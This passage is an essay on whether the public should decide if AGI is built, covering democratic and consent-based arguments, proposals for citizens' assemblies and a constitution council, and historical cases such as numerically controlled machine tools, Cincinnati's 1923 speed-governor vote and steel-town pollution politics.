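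The public events of 2026 did not provide the broad discussion that had been missing. The speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly ranged from socialists to nationalists, but all had come to call for curbs on AI. Johnson told CNN his objections, and Trump posted his on social media.

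## The view that the public should decide whether AGI is built

Most proposals for regulating AI assume that companies will keep trying to build AGI, and set conditions on how they do it. Some philosophers, political scientists and campaigners think the public should first decide whether anyone builds it. Some of them argue on democratic grounds that people have a right to govern changes this large. Others argue that people have a right to a say in dangers imposed on them.

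### Lazar and Pascal's argument

Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Pascal worked on AI and democracy in the Biden White House until 2023. In their 2024 essay, Lazar and Pascal argue roughly as follows:

1. AGI could change economies, politics, culture and communities more than any earlier innovation.
2. In a democracy the people are sovereign, and they govern as equals, at least through their representatives.
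3. AGI is not inevitable. It will exist only if people choose to build it, and societies have held back technologies before, such as human cloning.
4. At present a few people at a few companies are making that choice, and no board of directors can represent everyone whose life it would change.
5. Safety rules are necessary but don't fix this, because they shape a project that somebody has already chosen to pursue.
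6. The public should therefore decide whether it wants AGI at all.

Steps 1 and 2 don't establish step 6 by themselves. Printing, the contraceptive pill and the smartphone all changed the lives of people who never voted on them, and hardly anyone thinks the public should have voted on whether to allow them. The argument therefore needs a reason to treat AGI differently. Lazar and Pascal argue that even if engineers made AGI safe and obedient, it would by definition be better than most people at drafting, applying and enforcing rules, so clubs, schools and government agencies would be tempted to hand those jobs over. Once it did the jobs well, people would be tempted to let it choose which jobs mattered. When problems came faster than anyone could follow, they might give it a general authority to decide. Lazar and Pascal don't expect human supervisors to prevent this, because decades of research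 on automation suggest that people who only watch a machine do badly when they have to step in at critical moments.

Voters can usually correct an invention's effects later. For example, cities that rebuilt themselves around the car have since closed streets to it. If AGI took over the work of governing, voters might lose the ability to change course, which makes the decision to build it more like amending a constitution than approving a product. Many countries require a referendum or a supermajority for constitutional amendments. This is the strongest argument for letting the public decide, but it also invites an objection. If citizens will be too weak to refuse each small handover later, a critic may ask why anyone should trust them to decide whether AGI is built. A fair answer is that it's easier to decline something once, before anybody depends on it, than to keep declining it afterwards.

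Even if the public wanted AGI, it would still need some control over how companies built it. Lazar and Pascal think consultation can't provide that control, because the company still sets the agenda. In their example, the way of collecting and filtering training data that best serves the public may also be the least profitable. They expect investors' interests to prevail whatever the company's legal structure, because tens of billions of dollars have been invested. They point to OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after employees and investors revolted. In *AGI and Democracy*, a version of the essay for Harvard's Ash Center, they say that five of the world's seven most valuable companies have an explicit mission to achieve AGI.

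Democratic control, unlike democratic inputs, therefore requires at least that the public can put its own question on the agenda and answer no. Besides public oversight, Lazar and Pascal want a "public option", meaning AI research that serves only the public interest, alongside private research. They think the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing power, could grow into one with about ten times the commitment. A public lab would not depend on investors, but it would be another lab trying to build AGI, so it would help only after the public had decided that AGI should be built.

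### Consent to a shared danger

The case for letting the public decide can rest on risk alone, without a theory of democracy. A factory owner who stores explosives beside a school owes the parents more than a sincere promise to be careful. If AGI might kill everyone, as several of the people building it say, then its developers likewise owe the whole world more than a promise.

People routinely impose risks on each other without asking. If AGI carried a 1% chance of human extinction, the risk to a single American would be about the same as the lifetime chance of dying in a road accident, which most people tolerate. The objection to building AGI without the public's consent therefore can't rest only on the size of the risk to each person.

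The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social practice that works to her advantage. Driving arguably meets this standard, since most people use the roads and legislatures decide who may drive and how fast. AGI, as companies now pursue it, doesn't obviously meet it. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot would bear the full risk of extinction, while her share of the benefits would depend on the generosity of companies she can't influence. Extinction would also leave nobody to change the rules, whereas legislatures can revise traffic laws after fatal accidents.

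It's harder to say what would count as the farmer's consent. A surgeon can ask the patient, but asking eight billion people would give each of them a veto, and somebody would certainly use it. Infants can't answer, and neither can future generations, who would lose the most if humanity ended. Someone who stops using AI products still faces the same danger, so using them doesn't show consent, although a defender of the companies might point out that ChatGPT alone has more than a billion monthly users. David Hume made a similar argument in 1748 against the claim that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, though he would have to jump into the sea to leave.

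The hypothetical consent of reasonable people who knew the facts may not be enough to justify building AGI, because reasonable people differ. A 75-year-old with cancer might accept a 5% chance of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure, while the parents of a healthy baby might refuse a chance of one in a thousand. Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of argument on the grounds that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In practice, somebody also has to imagine what reasonable people would say, and at present that would be the companies. Hypothetical consent is still useful for ruling plans out, since there is no need to vote on a plan that no informed person could accept.

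That leaves representative consent, in which some people decide on behalf of the rest. It takes away each person's veto, which is a real loss when their life is at stake, but societies authorise wars and nuclear power stations this way. No other kind of consent could in practice authorise AGI, so the dispute is mostly about who the representatives should be.

### The Superintelligence Statement and public buy-in

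In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a one-sentence Superintelligence Statement based on a version of this view. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement covers superintelligence, not AGI, so a developer could sign it and still build a machine that matched a typical person.

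Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists an odd mix of first signers. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the pope on AI. Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek, who had complained in 2014 that people were dismissing the danger, also signed. The list shows that the demand isn't confined to one party, though not how many people support it.

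Russell described the statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. His description fits only the first condition. Under the second, a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would stay illegal until the public wanted it, so the statement is about who should decide as well as about safety.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was OK, and that "we did". The institute had in fact polled 2,000 American adults. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He apparently subtracted from 100 the 5% who wanted the fastest or least regulated development. But 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, which leaves 31% who took neither position. Those people didn't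 ask for a race, but there's no sign that they wanted a prohibition.

The statement does not define the public or specify how much buy-in counts as strong or how to measure it. Opinion polls would be the cheapest method, but the legal scholar Kevin Frazier doubts that they can settle such questions. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, he calls them only broad indicators of how people may judge different proposals. The AI Policy Institute's survey is evidence for his view, because support for the same ban depended heavily on the alternative offered.

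A better measure would fix the question, the population and the level of support required before anyone saw the answers. Researchers might give random samples of people in thirty countries the published safety evidence and opposing views of it, then ask whether companies should now build superintelligence. A treaty could require 60% support in most of those countries in two polls a year apart. Swiss constitutional amendments similarly need a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters. The 60% threshold and the other figures proposed here are arbitrary, as any others would be, but it matters that neither campaigners nor companies could choose them after seeing the results.

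The two conditions also affect each other. Someone who answers "not until it is proven safe" might well say yes once it is. Buy-in could therefore rise quickly if scientists reached a consensus, and a low figure today doesn't show that the public would refuse a safe superintelligence.

### What company leaders have said and done

Altman argued for public authority more bluntly than most of its academic supporters. In 2016 he told Tad Friend of *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. Ten years later, OpenAI has held no such election. Although its charter promises AI that benefits all of humanity, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out,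 that promise does not give the public a vote.

The companies did run consultations, several of which the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026. In 2023 OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to test ways of collecting public views on the use of AI. The programme was called Democratic Inputs to AI, and the name accurately describes the kind of consultation that worried Lazar and Pascal. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

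Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to gather principles from about 1,000 Americans in 2023, and trained an experimental model on them. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its model Claude, which sets out the values and rules it trains Claude to follow. A small internal team wrote the constitution, with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts. By then, Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, but they were customers, and the questions covered topics such as how they used AI and hoped to use it. Meta held large online discussions with ordinary people in dozens of countries, first about harassment in virtual reality and then about how chatbots should treat their users.

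Some of these exercises reached people whom no parliament had consulted about AI. But they were all about how the products should behave or what people wanted from them, and none gave participants a vote on whether to build AGI.

In September 2026 the leaders came closer to conceding that the decision wasn't theirs alone. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece from the campaign group Eumans, summarizes the three steps in Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down. Companies would give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, labs in democratic countries would share safety standards, and the world would coordinate with China where possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman made the same pledge. The Business Times' *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?* welcomes the pledges but considers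 them insufficient, because self-policing can't remove the commercial conflict of interest.

None of the three steps includes a public decision. Amodei wrote that the most effective route would be regulation covering every American frontier company, which would put the matter before elected politicians. However, he limited any slowdown to the size of America's lead over China, and Altman stressed that pacing doesn't mean stopping, so they offered to share authority only over speed. When the companies asked the government to set the pace, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that the labs were free to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary.

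### A global citizens' assembly

Landemore has long argued for giving such questions to citizens chosen by lot. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, June 2023) places the idea in a long tradition of participation that includes New England town meetings and Indian village assemblies. Landemore's August 2026 essay responds to a statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act. She notes that the statement mentions society once, as a beneficiary.

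Landemore's plan has three tiers, because nobody knows how much time there is. In the first, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people the same questions, such as what AI should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. AI models would condense the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months. In the second, people from around the world would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. The third and slowest tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the global assembly.

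The first tier depends on the companies whose power the plan is supposed to check, as Landemore acknowledges. Chatbot users aren't a fair sample of humanity, and she cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the values of AI models are often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, judges that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation of this kind. Landemore answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. But that correction took more than a century in many countries, and she wants to start with chatbots because she thinks there may be only a few years to act.

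The resulting constitution would have no legal force. Landemore compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments violate the declaration daily, but campaigners can cite it, and it gives violations greater consequences. She would also like those who refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and to chip supplies on favourable terms. Only governments and companies could impose these penalties, so the plan needs the cooperation of some of the bodies it would constrain.

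A month later, Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, gave a global assembly a narrower job. They think labs and governments would accept a slowdown if each could be sure the others were keeping to it. This requires verification, which the new evaluators could begin to supply, and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators that the labs engage and that apply the labs' own thresholds can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

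China might understandably distrust an American auditor, but it's less clear why it would trust an assembly chosen by lottery. If such an assembly had 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 170 would come from China, a similar number from India, and only about 40 from the United States, which has most of the leading companies. The US government would have to accept the judgment of a body that was 96% foreign. The Chinese government would have to let its citizens speak freely about a strategic technology, or other members would doubt that they were giving their own views. Members would also rely on technical experts to explain what was happening inside a lab, so the assembly could add impartial judgment to an inspection but couldn't replace one.

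Assemblies are also slow, since a good one takes months and a dangerous incident may unfold in hours. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes convening the assembly in advance to set limits within which officials could act quickly in an emergency. An assembly could review afterwards whether the officials had acted legitimately.

Some efforts to involve citizens in AI governance are already under way. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a global assembly that organisers were setting up with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation within international AI governance, sent the United Nations recommendations in July 2026 for its next global meeting on the subject. Neither effort has power over AI developers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's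 *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating too much on random selection and deliberation, and notes that AI labs have funded work inspired by these ideas. Labs have obvious reasons to prefer an advisory assembly to a legislature that can fine them, though this doesn't discredit the ideas.

### A council to choose model constitutions

Frazier's own proposal is more modest, and a single government could adopt it. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), he sketches a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, chosen at random to represent the country and serving for two years. After three months of instruction in how AI works and how developers use constitutions to train it, they would select three constitutions from a pool of submissions, without drafting any themselves. Submissions could come from frontier labs, research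 organisations, and any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test how models behave under each candidate constitution and could recall the council if a leap in capabilities made one inadequate. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train a model on one of the three. Frazier expects few companies to refuse, and thinks large firms and other buyers would come to prefer models that met the same standard.

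He argues that whoever writes a model's constitution shapes the model, and that no formal democratic body currently oversees this work. He also warns the companies that they need a social licence, the informal public acceptance without which an industry meets constant resistance, and that ignoring this need could lead to a mass movement against AI.

The council would need no new power to punish anyone and no treaty with China, because the government is the customer. Its choices would have consequences, unlike those of most consultations. But experts from government and industry would write the teaching materials, and the labs could supply most of the candidates. Companies could also keep selling models with other constitutions to everyone else.

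More seriously, the council would decide what character a powerful model should have only after somebody had decided to build it. The petition route might help a little. Campaigners could propose a constitution that forbade a model to help design a more powerful successor. If the council chose only constitutions of that kind, the public would have made at least one decision about the development of AGI, though the company could still use a different model for the research.

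### Whether elected governments are enough

The obvious objection to all these designs is that democracies already have elected representatives, whom voters can remove, unlike people chosen by lottery. Lazar and Pascal could accept much of this, since they allow the people to govern through representatives. On their argument, an act of Congress authorising or forbidding AGI would be a democratic decision, but they object that no such act exists.

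A defender of the present arrangement can answer that a legislature also decides when it leaves something alone, since people in a free society may build what the law doesn't forbid. That is true of most products, but makers of new medicines and nuclear power stations must get permission first. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AGI developers should need permission too, in which case political deadlock would stop them instead of letting them continue.

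Deadlock over AI legislation is quite likely. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published after the November 2026 elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin calls government policy on AI and the stated wishes of voters "massively out of sync". He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House of Representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even voting together they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Trump was elected too, and his veto is part of how Americans have agreed to govern themselves. But voters chose him and the new Congress on many issues at once, and Wiblin estimates that AI was only about the fourth or fifth most important reason for the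 result.

An assembly could help by giving politicians a considered public answer to one question. It would first have to earn people's trust, which is scarce. Rose (2026) reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but few agree on who should do it. In one survey he cites, people trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry, so it isn't obvious that they would trust a hundred citizens chosen at random.

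### Who would be entitled to vote, and on what

Even a perfect American democracy would represent only about 4% of the people AGI would affect. If everyone affected must have a vote, all of humanity must vote, and there is no world parliament. The closest substitute is a United Nations panel that supplies evidence, which governments may use or ignore. According to Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, all 193 member states set up the panel of 40 researchers, and it published its first assessment of AI in July 2026.

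The objection is stronger against a vote to build AGI than against a vote not to. If Americans vote to build it, they expose Kenyans and Peruvians to the danger, whereas if they vote against it, Kenyans and Peruvians lose some possible benefits but face no new danger from American labs. A national majority therefore has a better claim to refuse AGI than to authorise it. This reasoning fails if another country would build AGI instead, perhaps less carefully, as many opponents of restraint believe.

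Majorities can also be mistaken. Most voters can't judge whether a safety test is any good, and a vote won't make an unsafe machine safe. The Superintelligence Statement also requires scientists to agree, which guards against an overconfident public but not an overly fearful one. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and if AGI could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each year of needless refusal would mean six million preventable deaths.

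If a majority voted against building AGI, sick people who might have been saved by it would be bound by the fears of the healthy. If 51% voted to build it, they could gamble with the lives of the other 49%. Requiring a supermajority to approve AGI protects that 49% at the expense of the sick. Supporters of a high bar usually reply that a society can later reverse a refusal, but not extinction. That is a good reason to treat the two errors differently, although a later reversal would not help people who died while waiting.

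How much people would lose by refusing AGI depends on whether medicine needs it. Many who signed the statement think it doesn't, and want AI tools for specific problems instead. Tang holds a similar view. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), she compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. She would let tools that people know to be safe, such as translation, keep accelerating, and would move computing power to them from systems that nobody understands. If a cautious majority refused AGI, the sick would lose little if such tools could find most of the cures, but a great deal if Amodei is right that the great gains need a "country of geniuses". Voters would have to decide while experts still disagreed about which is true.

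## The view that technology is imposed for economic gain

Voters have seldom had the say over a new technology that Lazar and Pascal want them to have over AGI. Usually an investor or a manager decides what to build and where to install it, and everybody else adapts. Some historians, political theorists and economists think this is no accident, because the people who decide pick machines that enrich them or strengthen their position. If they are right, the long lack of discussion about AGI is not unusual. The view also appears within the technology industry. Rose, who works on AI at IBM and used to work at Meta, writes of a model in which technology is "imposed upon a skeptical public".

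A technology can be imposed in the weak sense that nobody asked the people it affects whether they wanted it, or in the strong sense that they would have refused it. Nearly all everyday technology, such as kitchen appliances, is imposed in the weak sense. It is much harder to show that a technology was imposed in the strong sense, and the best-known cases only partly support that claim.

### Sleepwalking and steering

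The political theorist Langdon Winner compared modern societies to sleepwalkers. He thought people argue about a new law for years but let new machines change their work and towns with hardly any discussion, partly because they see a machine as a neutral tool that anyone can pick up or put down. Once a technology spreads, it is no longer a neutral tool that people can freely take or leave. Someone without a telephone in a town where most people have one is worse off than people were before anyone had one.

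According to the university notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, Winner thought the belief that technical change is unstoppable was too sweeping and too passive, because it ignores the real choices people make along the way. Ethics Unwrapped's *Technological Somnambulism*, a teaching resource from the University of Texas, extends his warning to AI and gives the Amish as an example of people who choose their technology deliberately. One Amish community put a single telephone in its centre for emergencies, while the Amish took up solar power faster than almost anyone.

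In *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, Winner agreed that social and economic forces shape machines. One of his examples was the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed and which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Technology can be imposed in this way without anyone intending harm. Winner saw no plot in the harvester's development. The researchers worked on the problems of an industry that large growers dominated, and large growers got what they needed.

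In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that higher productivity raises wages only if the technology makes an extra worker more useful, instead of merely replacing one, and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Many economists expect that when firms produce more per worker, they will want more workers and pay will rise, which Acemoglu and Johnson call the "productivity bandwagon". A self-checkout till saves the supermarket a cashier's wage but hardly makes shopping more efficient, so it creates little new wealth to fund jobs elsewhere. They write that in the first decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution, most workers worked longer hours for little or no extra pay. Wages rose steadily only later in the nineteenth century, when new industries needed more labour and workers had won some political power.

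Greed plays a smaller part in the book than readers might expect. Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal, persuaded thousands of French investors to fund a canal without locks in Panama, and about 20,000 people died before the scheme collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson think he was sincere. His standing let him make other people act on his vision, and the labourers who died of yellow fever were in no position to object. This combination of sincere belief and influence describes the founders of AI companies better than a simple profit motive does, since several of them talked about AGI for years before there was money in it.

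*Power and Progress* is weakest on foresight. Predicting which inventions will help workers is harder than identifying them in hindsight, and a committee in 1800 might well have banned the steam engine and subsidised something useless. Acemoglu and Johnson need only the more modest claim that the gains would have spread sooner if a wider group had made the decisions, which is plausible but can't be tested experimentally.

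### Two ways to automate a machine tool

After the Second World War, American manufacturers wanted to automate machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. Skilled machinists ran these tools by hand, so they largely set the pace of work.

Engineers at General Electric developed one way to automate machine tools, called record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. The other way was numerical control, in which an engineer, usually in an office away from the shop floor, described the part mathematically and turned the description into cutting instructions. At least in principle, numerical control removed the need for a machinist's skill, which record-playback required for every new part.

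From 1949, the Air Force paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop numerical control because it wanted aircraft parts with complicated shapes. The military spent $62 million on development alone, according to teaching notes on Noble's essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*. The early machines performed badly and cost too much for small firms. The engineers had assumed that programming would be trivial because they didn't realise how much of the machinists' knowledge had never been written down. Numerical control still replaced record-playback almost completely.

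In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble denied that numerical control had prevailed simply because it was the better technology. Managers who had just come through the great strikes of 1945 and 1946 liked a system that moved decisions from machinists to an office they supervised. The officers and engineers who supplied the money and the designs had their own reasons for wanting complete control of the process. According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary from the Society for the History of Technology, Noble argued that military preference and money decided the outcome, although numerical control had no clear economic advantage.

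Noble's case is therefore better evidence that technology is imposed than that the motive is economic gain. If he was right, managers wanted control badly enough to accept a doubtful return, and taxpayers covered much of the cost. Even then, managers didn't get full control, because machinists still had to stand by and correct faulty programs. The same kind of machine could also be used under very different arrangements of power. At Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer where the union had bargained for a say over new technology, Noble found machinists routinely editing the programs themselves.

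Noble's critics included people who shared his sympathies. The labour historian David Brody accused him of dogmatism and, as SHOT recounts, saw a gap between what the military wanted and what corporations wanted. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought Noble had disregarded economic explanations. In an exchange in *The New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and James Fallows both doubted that the new machines had deskilled workers. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company in Michigan, wrote that aerospace bureaucracies of the kind Noble had studied owned less than a tenth of the installed machines. Most were in small job shops, where he thought numerical control demanded more skill. Fallows, who had praised the book's history, found this part of its argument far less persuasive.

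Numerical control also had a technical advantage. It can produce shapes that no machinist could, whereas record-playback can copy only what a person can cut by hand. Computers also soon became cheap, so numerical control might well have prevailed by 1980 even if managers had thought highly of their machinists. Noble gives good evidence that power decided which method was funded first, but weaker evidence that it decided which one prevailed.

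AI developers face a similar choice between tools that extend workers' skills and systems that replace workers. AGI is by definition closer to the second, so a buyer who wanted to keep human workers would have little reason to ask for it.

### How the street became a road

In 1920 most Americans thought that anyone, including children at play, could use a city street if they didn't endanger or obstruct others. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how that changed within about a decade. People bought cars because they were faster than horses, but that speed made cars unwelcome. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour. Judges and juries usually sided with pedestrians, and a Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists". Cars probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of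 those killed in cities were pedestrians.

Since drivers ignored the speed limits, some people proposed enforcing them with a governor, a device that stops a car from going above a set speed. In one survey of police chiefs, 318 wanted cities to require governors and 161 didn't. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance that would limit every car in the city to 25 miles per hour, and the question went on the ballot in November 1923.

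The ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* reports that opponents raised $7,365.50, about five times as much as supporters, and bought full-page advertisements warning that the ordinance would build a wall around the city. Norton describes the opposition as a massive, well-funded campaign by frightened motor interests.

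But money may not explain a majority of 87%. The opponents had 2,200 donors, some of them large corporations, and spent about seven cents per vote cast. The Central Labor Council, the Academy of Medicine and the Chamber of Commerce supported them. They also had a good practical argument, since a driver could shift into neutral and coast down Cincinnati's hills at high speed. One manufacturer, who had once hit a four-year-old with his car, funded the entire campaign for the ordinance. At least two-thirds of the people who signed the petitions didn't vote for the measure. Signing a petition takes about as little effort as agreeing with a pollster, so the petition and poll numbers that campaigners quote may overstate how many people would vote for a measure.

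Cincinnati voters had a choice and rejected restraint. Motor interests in other cities were already working to change the public's idea of what a street was for, which was never put to a vote. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned in 1920 that bad publicity about deaths could lead to almost unbearable restrictions. He wanted people to learn that streets are made for vehicles. The word "jaywalker" helped, because a "jay" was a country bumpkin who didn't know how to behave in town. In Grand Rapids, Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place. In New York, a clown amused the crowd by letting a slow Model T bump him repeatedly from behind.

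Police and safety reformers also took part in these campaigns, and they had good reason to, since cars were killing people who walked as they always had. Some historians think that Americans simply preferred to drive. Norton cites Scott Bottles, who concluded from the case of Los Angeles that the public chose the car over mass transport. Both accounts can be true at different times. By 1930, when most people accepted that streets were chiefly for motor traffic, buying a car was a sensible choice for an individual, partly because of the earlier campaigns.

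### Issues that never reach a vote

Cincinnati's campaigners got their question on a ballot, but the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz thought that power often works earlier, by keeping a question from coming up. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they complained that researchers looked for power only where somebody made a decision, and so missed the practice of confining politics to "safe" issues. A non-decision results when power keeps an issue from reaching public debate or a vote.

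Under their strict definition, A has power over B only if the two disagree, B gives way because he fears losing something he values more, and B knows what A expects of him. The most famous study of non-decisions fits this definition poorly, because it concerns a company whose executives hardly asked for anything.

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, whereas U.S. Steel had built Gary and employed much of the town. Crenson found little sign that the company had fought against controls. When a campaigner complained, its executives would agree that the smoke was terrible and then do nothing, which left him without an opponent. Crenson thought local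 politicians held back because they could guess what the company wanted. In interviews from 51 American cities, he also found that pollution tended to get less attention where industry had a reputation for power, even allowing for how dirty the air was.

Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, found a similar silence about water pollution in Gary. The steel mill discharged about a ton of cyanide a day, but water pollution had never been an issue in local politics before the mayoral election of 1967. Richard Hatcher won that election promising a local law against it, but didn't pass one. When his health commissioner arrived at the mill in 1971 with a search warrant and sample bottles, the superintendent called it a "raid". Greer attributes the inaction partly to a "tacit fear" that U.S. Steel would leave if the city pressed the company, which he thought had some basis.

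Greer also gives less sinister reasons. Hatcher lacked a council majority in his first term, and his officials knew little about the river. Most important, the current carried the waste away from Gary's water intake and towards Chicago's. Any city might neglect pollution that flows to somebody else, whoever its main employer is.

In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Geoffrey Debnam objects that the term "non-decision" covers both covert control by particular people and a bias built into the way a community does things. A researcher who counts both can treat almost any neglected issue as proof of somebody's power. Crenson's study mostly avoids this problem because he had East Chicago for comparison.

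The sociologist Steven Lukes went further. According to *Lukes on power* (2010), he thought the most effective use of power prevents conflict by shaping what people want. He insisted that claims about people's real interests must be open to refutation, but it is hard to say what would refute the claim that pedestrians in 1930 had come to want the wrong thing.

The comparison between Gary and East Chicago has no equivalent for AGI, because no two comparable countries differ in whether their leading AI laboratories belong to one firm or many. The AI companies also behaved differently from U.S. Steel, since their chief executives drew attention to the risk by signing the 2023 statement on extinction. But they have been much less willing to offer a choice that includes not building AGI. Politicians do have a version of Gary's fear, because any state or country that restrains AI developers may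 expect them to move elsewhere or a rival to take the lead. As in Gary, this fear can be reasonable and still serve the industry's interests well.

### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains, without relying on threats or propaganda, why small groups organise more readily than large ones. Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $10 million each and be worth $3 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $300 million and the companies would lose $100 million. But each company has good reason to spend a few million dollars fighting the rule, while no citizen has any reason to give up an evening to support it, especially as she'll get her $3 if others do the work.

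Cincinnati's pedestrians behaved as Olson would predict when they gave nothing to the campaign for speed governors. His logic also helps explain why Americans fight data centres harder than they fight AGI, since a data centre affects a few thousand neighbours while the risks of AGI fall on everybody. Avoiding a risk of death is worth far more than $3 to each person, but one person's effort changes the risk so little that people are still tempted to leave the work to others.

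Large groups sometimes overcome the tendency Olson described. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 despite opposition from some of the country's best-organised industries. The political scientist James Q. Wilson credited such laws to political entrepreneurs, people who make a career of an issue that voters care about but won't organise around. Bernie Sanders is clearly trying to do this with AI.

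Unequal organisation matters more when the companies and the public would accept different risks. The following figures are purely illustrative. Society gains 100 if a new technology succeeds and loses 1,000 if it causes a catastrophe. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, going ahead is worthwhile on average only when

100 × (1 − *p*) > 1,000 × *p*,

which means a risk below 100/1,100, or about 9%. The firm that builds the technology keeps 10 of the gain and can lose only 20, because its shareholders can't lose more than they put in. It will go ahead when

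10 × (1 − *p*) > 20 × *p*,

which means a risk below 10/30, or about 33%. At a risk of 20%, the firm can expect to gain 4 and society to lose 120. Nobody at the firm has to be reckless or dishonest. The firm gets a tenth of the gain but bears only a fiftieth of the loss.

In principle a court could fix this by making the firm pay for more of the damage. But the firm would stop at 9% only if it stood to lose 100, and it has just 20. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, and the usual remedies are compulsory insurance or rules that apply before anything goes wrong. After human extinction, no court could make the firm pay anything at all.

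The simple version exaggerates the gap in the case of extinction, because an executive who expects to die in the catastrophe would lose more than a shareholding. A gap remains because the rest of humanity would die too, and most people have much less to gain from success. Competition can also widen the gap. If a rival will build the same machine with the same risk, a firm that stops gives up the 10 without escaping the catastrophe, so it may as well carry on however high the risk.

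Dario Amodei said in 2025 that he saw about a 25% chance of things going really badly with AI. The 9% and 33% figures are invented, so it means nothing that his estimate falls between them. But his estimate shows that a company can keep building AI even when its own head considers the risk very high.

### AI money and the fight over state laws

As of February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest around $650 billion that year, most of it in AI and the data centres that run it. Spending on this scale gives the companies a reason to oppose delay, since a half-finished data centre earns nothing and its chips age quickly.

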